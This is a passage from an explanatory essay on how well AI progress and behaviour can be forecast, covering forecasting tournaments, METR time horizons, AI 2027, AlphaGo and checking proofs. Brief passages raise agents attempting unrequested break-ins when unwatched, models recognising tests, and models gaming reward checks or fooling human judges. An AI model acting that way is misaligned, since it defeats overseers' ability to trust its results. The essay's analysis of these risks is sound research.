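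Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make statistical predictions, and quotes several critics of the idea that superintelligence would make the future unknowable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if several superintelligent systems competed, economics would let us predict some of their behaviour. He also suggests that we could predict a lot from their builders' values. That assumes builders can pass on the values they intend, which experiments on emergent misalignment give reason to doubt. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposes using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. This seems right, but it leaves many futures possible, including some that would be hard to foresee. An air conditioner breaks no law of physics, but Arbital notes that someone from the 11th century who saw a sketch of one would not realise that it could cool a house.

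Yampolskiy's proof doesn't establish its conclusion that completely safe AI is impossible, because we can sometimes be sure that something is true of every action a system could take without knowing which one it will choose. If a thermostat physically can't heat a room above 25 degrees, it will stay within that limit however clever its control program is. But nobody knows how to build a similar limit that stops an AI from doing serious harm.

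### Easy and hard predictions

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. For example, it is easy to predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, but hard to predict the path of each molecule. They think it is hard to predict when someone will build a superintelligence, what it will want, or how it would defeat humanity, but easy to predict that everyone would die if someone built one with anything like today's methods.

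They argue that developers grow AI systems through training and can't choose what the systems end up wanting. In their view, very few of the goals a system might have would be best achieved by keeping people alive and free. They conclude that people would lose a conflict with a much more capable system.

The prediction about ice is easy because almost every possible movement of the molecules leads to the same result. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore works only if almost every goal that training might produce leads to human extinction. Emergent misalignment, which surprised even safety researchers, is good evidence for their first step. The evidence for the rest is much weaker. A system's unintended goals might be modest or conflict with each other, and nobody has observed a superintelligence, whereas people have watched ice melt countless times.

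The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader criticism in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three bases for estimating the probability that AI will cause human extinction. The first is past frequency, which insurers use for car accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is a tested theory, like the one astronomers use to calculate the paths of asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records.

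Nobody can tell from outcomes which of these estimates is better. If a forecaster gives a kind of event a 1% chance, we would need about 300 comparable cases without one to have good evidence that the forecast was too high, and humanity has only one case. This is a strong objection to relying on any particular number, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. A government that rejects all the estimates still has to decide what to do.

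### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

The tournament also asked short-term questions, which we can score. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and *superforecasters* (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) answered 172 questions, of which 38 now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities they assigned to what actually happened in AI:

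| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected much slower progress. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have made all four mistakes, so the mistakes are not independent. The forecasters were not pessimistic about all technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

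Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of assuming no change or continuing the existing trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. People's accuracy had no clear relationship to their estimates of long-term risk, so we can't use these results to decide whether to trust the worried forecasters or the unworried ones.

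Expert forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so we can't learn much about the date from a forecast that moves by 69 years with the wording.

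In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel that repeatedly asks experts for predictions, which should make it easier to see how their views change. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. It found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

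This doesn't show that company leaders are good forecasters, because people who always predict fast progress will look good in a period of fast progress. Some predictions have also been too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking there were good arguments that by August 2025 models might be able to do software tasks that take a person eight hours. GPT-5's actual figure was a little over two hours.

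### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story of the next few years, with numerical predictions that could turn out wrong. In the story, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but their median dates were later because their forecasts spread much of the probability over later years.

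Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's creators, graded it in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, they calculated the pace of real progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. If the scenario has a test score rising from 40 to 60 over some period and the real score only reaches 53, the pace is 13/20, or 65%. They found an overall pace of about 65% and judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. The overall figure depends on how they combined the numerical predictions, since a plain average gives 75%. In July, with more data, they raised their own estimate to about 75%.

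METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated progress at about twice the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In November, this led the forecasters to think that the speed-up from AI, an important part of the scenario, was five months ahead of schedule. In August, the most aggressive forecaster in the group had given a 50% chance that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029. By November, all of them expected it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

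A scenario can therefore be behind schedule by one measure and ahead by another. The new forecasts also depend heavily on an estimate that outsiders can't check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR noted that much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

The size of the revisions shows how uncertain these forecasts are. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revising a forecast when evidence arrives is sensible, but if forecasters keep moving their dates in the same direction, they could have made their earlier forecasts more accurate with larger revisions at the start.

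### Extrapolating METR's time horizons

Many of these forecasts rely on METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Pay skilled people to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take when they succeed.
2. Have an AI agent attempt each task six times.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success for tasks of each length.
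4. Find the length at which the chance is 50%. This is the agent's *time horizon*.

A time horizon of 27 hours refers to how long tasks take a person, and the agent usually finishes them much sooner. The agent also can't be relied on for shorter tasks. Suppose its chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is 1 / (1 + t/27). It will then succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of up to 6.75 hours, but at least 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 16 minutes.

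*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

If the doubling time is d months, the horizon after m months will be 27 × 2^(m/d) hours. For one year and 3.6 months, this gives 27 × 2^3.33, or about 270 hours. Slower rates give very different results:

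| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| 5 months | 140 hours | 750 hours |
| 7 months | 90 hours | 290 hours |

We can test the method on past data. In March 2025, 20 months before the new figures, the horizon was about an hour. Doubling every seven months, the long-run trend, would have raised it to about 7 hours, which was much too low. Doubling every four months would have raised it to 32 hours, which was a good forecast. The forecaster's main problem is knowing which part of the past to extrapolate from.

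Recent data can also mislead forecasters. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra soon raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100, as Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts. The November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the original forecast. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks have changed, but Cotra may have reacted too strongly to a noisy measurement. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equivalent to 13 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

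*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon were too high by that factor, models would reach any given level about four months later than forecast. An error in the doubling time would affect forecasts more, because its effect grows over time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could cause such an error.

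Very long tasks may not have a meaningful length. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split the job of fixing one small bug, but that most year-long projects consist of many shorter jobs. A team of agents that can reliably do two-week jobs might therefore complete some projects of almost any size.

It is also unclear what horizon a milestone such as automated coding requires. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness of their method and doubt that any finite horizon would be enough. Earlier that year, Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the horizon required for automated coding, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. With the horizon doubling every four months, as he estimated at the time, this change alone brings the predicted date forward by about six months.

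### Tests and ordinary work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such curves greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. It compares them with data that OpenAI and Google published on how well AI performs work inside the companies. An extrapolation from other test scores implied that the best models in September should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 26.7 hours. The companies' data imply that the task length for the same success rate is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

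Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's figure of 27 hours in November was for 50% reliability, and on the curve above it would correspond to only about 7 hours at 80%. That is still about 35 times OpenAI's figure. Most of the rest probably comes from the difference between tidy tests and ordinary work. METR designs tasks that need no background knowledge and have clear criteria for success, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam also acknowledges the objection that some of the work given to the models may have been impossible.

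METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use automatic checks to train models on mathematics and code, but they have no equally good check for the choice of a research question. A curve fitted to results on tasks that can be checked automatically may therefore be of little use for predicting how models will do on tasks that require judgement.

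### Forecasting ability and forecasting conduct

These forecasts all concern AI's abilities, which are easier to forecast than its behaviour. Developers train models to get higher scores, so ability tends to rise over time and forecasters can extend the trend, as they do with scaling laws. Behaviour has no such steady direction, since a change in the training data can make the next model more or less honest. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.4 before its release predicted rates of misbehaviour no better overall than assuming they would stay the same.

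A forecast of ability shows which kinds of behavior will become possible. If the horizon reaches 270 hours, agents will complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert nearly seven working weeks. Some of those tasks might involve breaking into computer systems. The forecast does not predict whether an agent will attempt a break-in that nobody asked for, which depends on its goals, its instructions and whether it thinks anyone is watching.

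Errors in forecasting ability and behaviour also have different effects. If a forecaster expects a horizon of 140 hours and it turns out to be 270, companies will be able to automate more work than they planned for. A forecast that an agent will stay within its task can be right a million times and then fail once, with serious consequences. Stronger models may also be better at recognising tests, which can make their test results less reliable.

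However, people won't have to make these forecasts alone. GPT-5.6 Sol was already better than machine learning researchers at predicting the side effects of training data. If one AI system can predict another, the gap in ability that worried Vinge matters less. But people would then have to decide whether to trust the forecasts, and they can only check the forecasting system's record on cases whose outcomes they already know.

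### Move 37

People also struggle to explain an output that is better than anything they could produce. In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where human players would normally avoid playing so early. Commentators thought the move might be a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and experts came to admire the move.

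AlphaGo had one network that suggested moves and another that estimated who would win. A search program used both to look ahead. AlphaGo's developers found in its records that it had put the chance of a human playing move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol at about 1 in 10,000. It chose the move anyway because the search rated the resulting positions highly. This explanation is correct, but it would apply to any unusual move AlphaGo made, so a Go player couldn't learn from it what was good about this one.

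Experts have since explained the move by its influence over the centre of the board. A single win can't confirm this, since AlphaGo might have won with an ordinary move too. We could measure how good the move was by having a strong program play thousands of games from the same position, half with the move and half without it. To test the experts' explanation, we would also have to change the position so that the centre mattered less, and see whether the move's advantage disappeared.

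Lee won the fourth game with a surprising move of his own, after which AlphaGo played badly. Even when we know the stronger player's goal, we can only say that it will probably win.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to find ideas in it that people don't have, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023):

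1. They collected positions in which AlphaZero clearly preferred one line of play to another, and recorded its activations along both.
2. They looked for a direction in the activations that always scored at least as high along the preferred line, using as few neurons as possible. Each such direction was a candidate for a concept.
3. They kept the directions that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between people.
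4. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed the concept, and kept the concept only if this helped it find the right moves in new positions.

Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the second set. With so few players, this is limited evidence, and some of the improvement may have come simply from learning to expect unusual moves.

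The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, much as the weaker program did, without anyone having to put them into words. They therefore became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves without necessarily being able to explain them. They also became better at finding good moves, as Vinge's principle implies. The method relies on knowing AlphaZero's goal and being able to compare the moves it preferred with those it rejected. Neither condition is met when a language model gives advice about how to run a company.

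### Checking an answer without explaining it

Sometimes we can check an answer without an explanation of how it was produced. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. But if someone suggests 89 and 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them, whether the person calculated, guessed or copied the numbers.

A computer-checked proof works the same way. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. It proves that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, up to a hundred years of running time in total. Nobody has to study that work to know that the proof is correct, because each step is written in a formal language and a program checks that it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules.

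People disagree about how the agents arrived at the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute is about credit, and the proof is valid either way.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, because a checker would accept a valid proof about the wrong equations. Checking a proof also doesn't show mathematicians which idea made it work or where else they could use that idea. To learn this, they need an explanation of the proof, but still not of the model.

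Most outputs are harder to check than a proof:

| Output | How to check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Factors of a number | Multiply them | Nothing important |
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Computer program | Run tests | What it does with untested inputs |
| Design for a new drug | Run a randomised trial | Rare side effects and effects on other kinds of patients |
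| Plan for a company | Follow it and wait | What would have happened otherwise |

Checking works best when we can state exactly what we want and testing for it takes less work than producing it. A program can move up the table if someone writes a complete specification and the model proves that the program meets it. But a specification covers only what its writer thought of, so a proof that a program sorts a list correctly doesn't show that it keeps the list private.

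If a model's reward depends on passing a test, the model may also learn to pass the test without doing the task. METR already has people review suspicious runs for this before it publishes a time horizon. A proof checker is hard to exploit because it is small and its rules are fixed. A person judging a business plan is much easier to fool, especially if the model understands business better than the person does.
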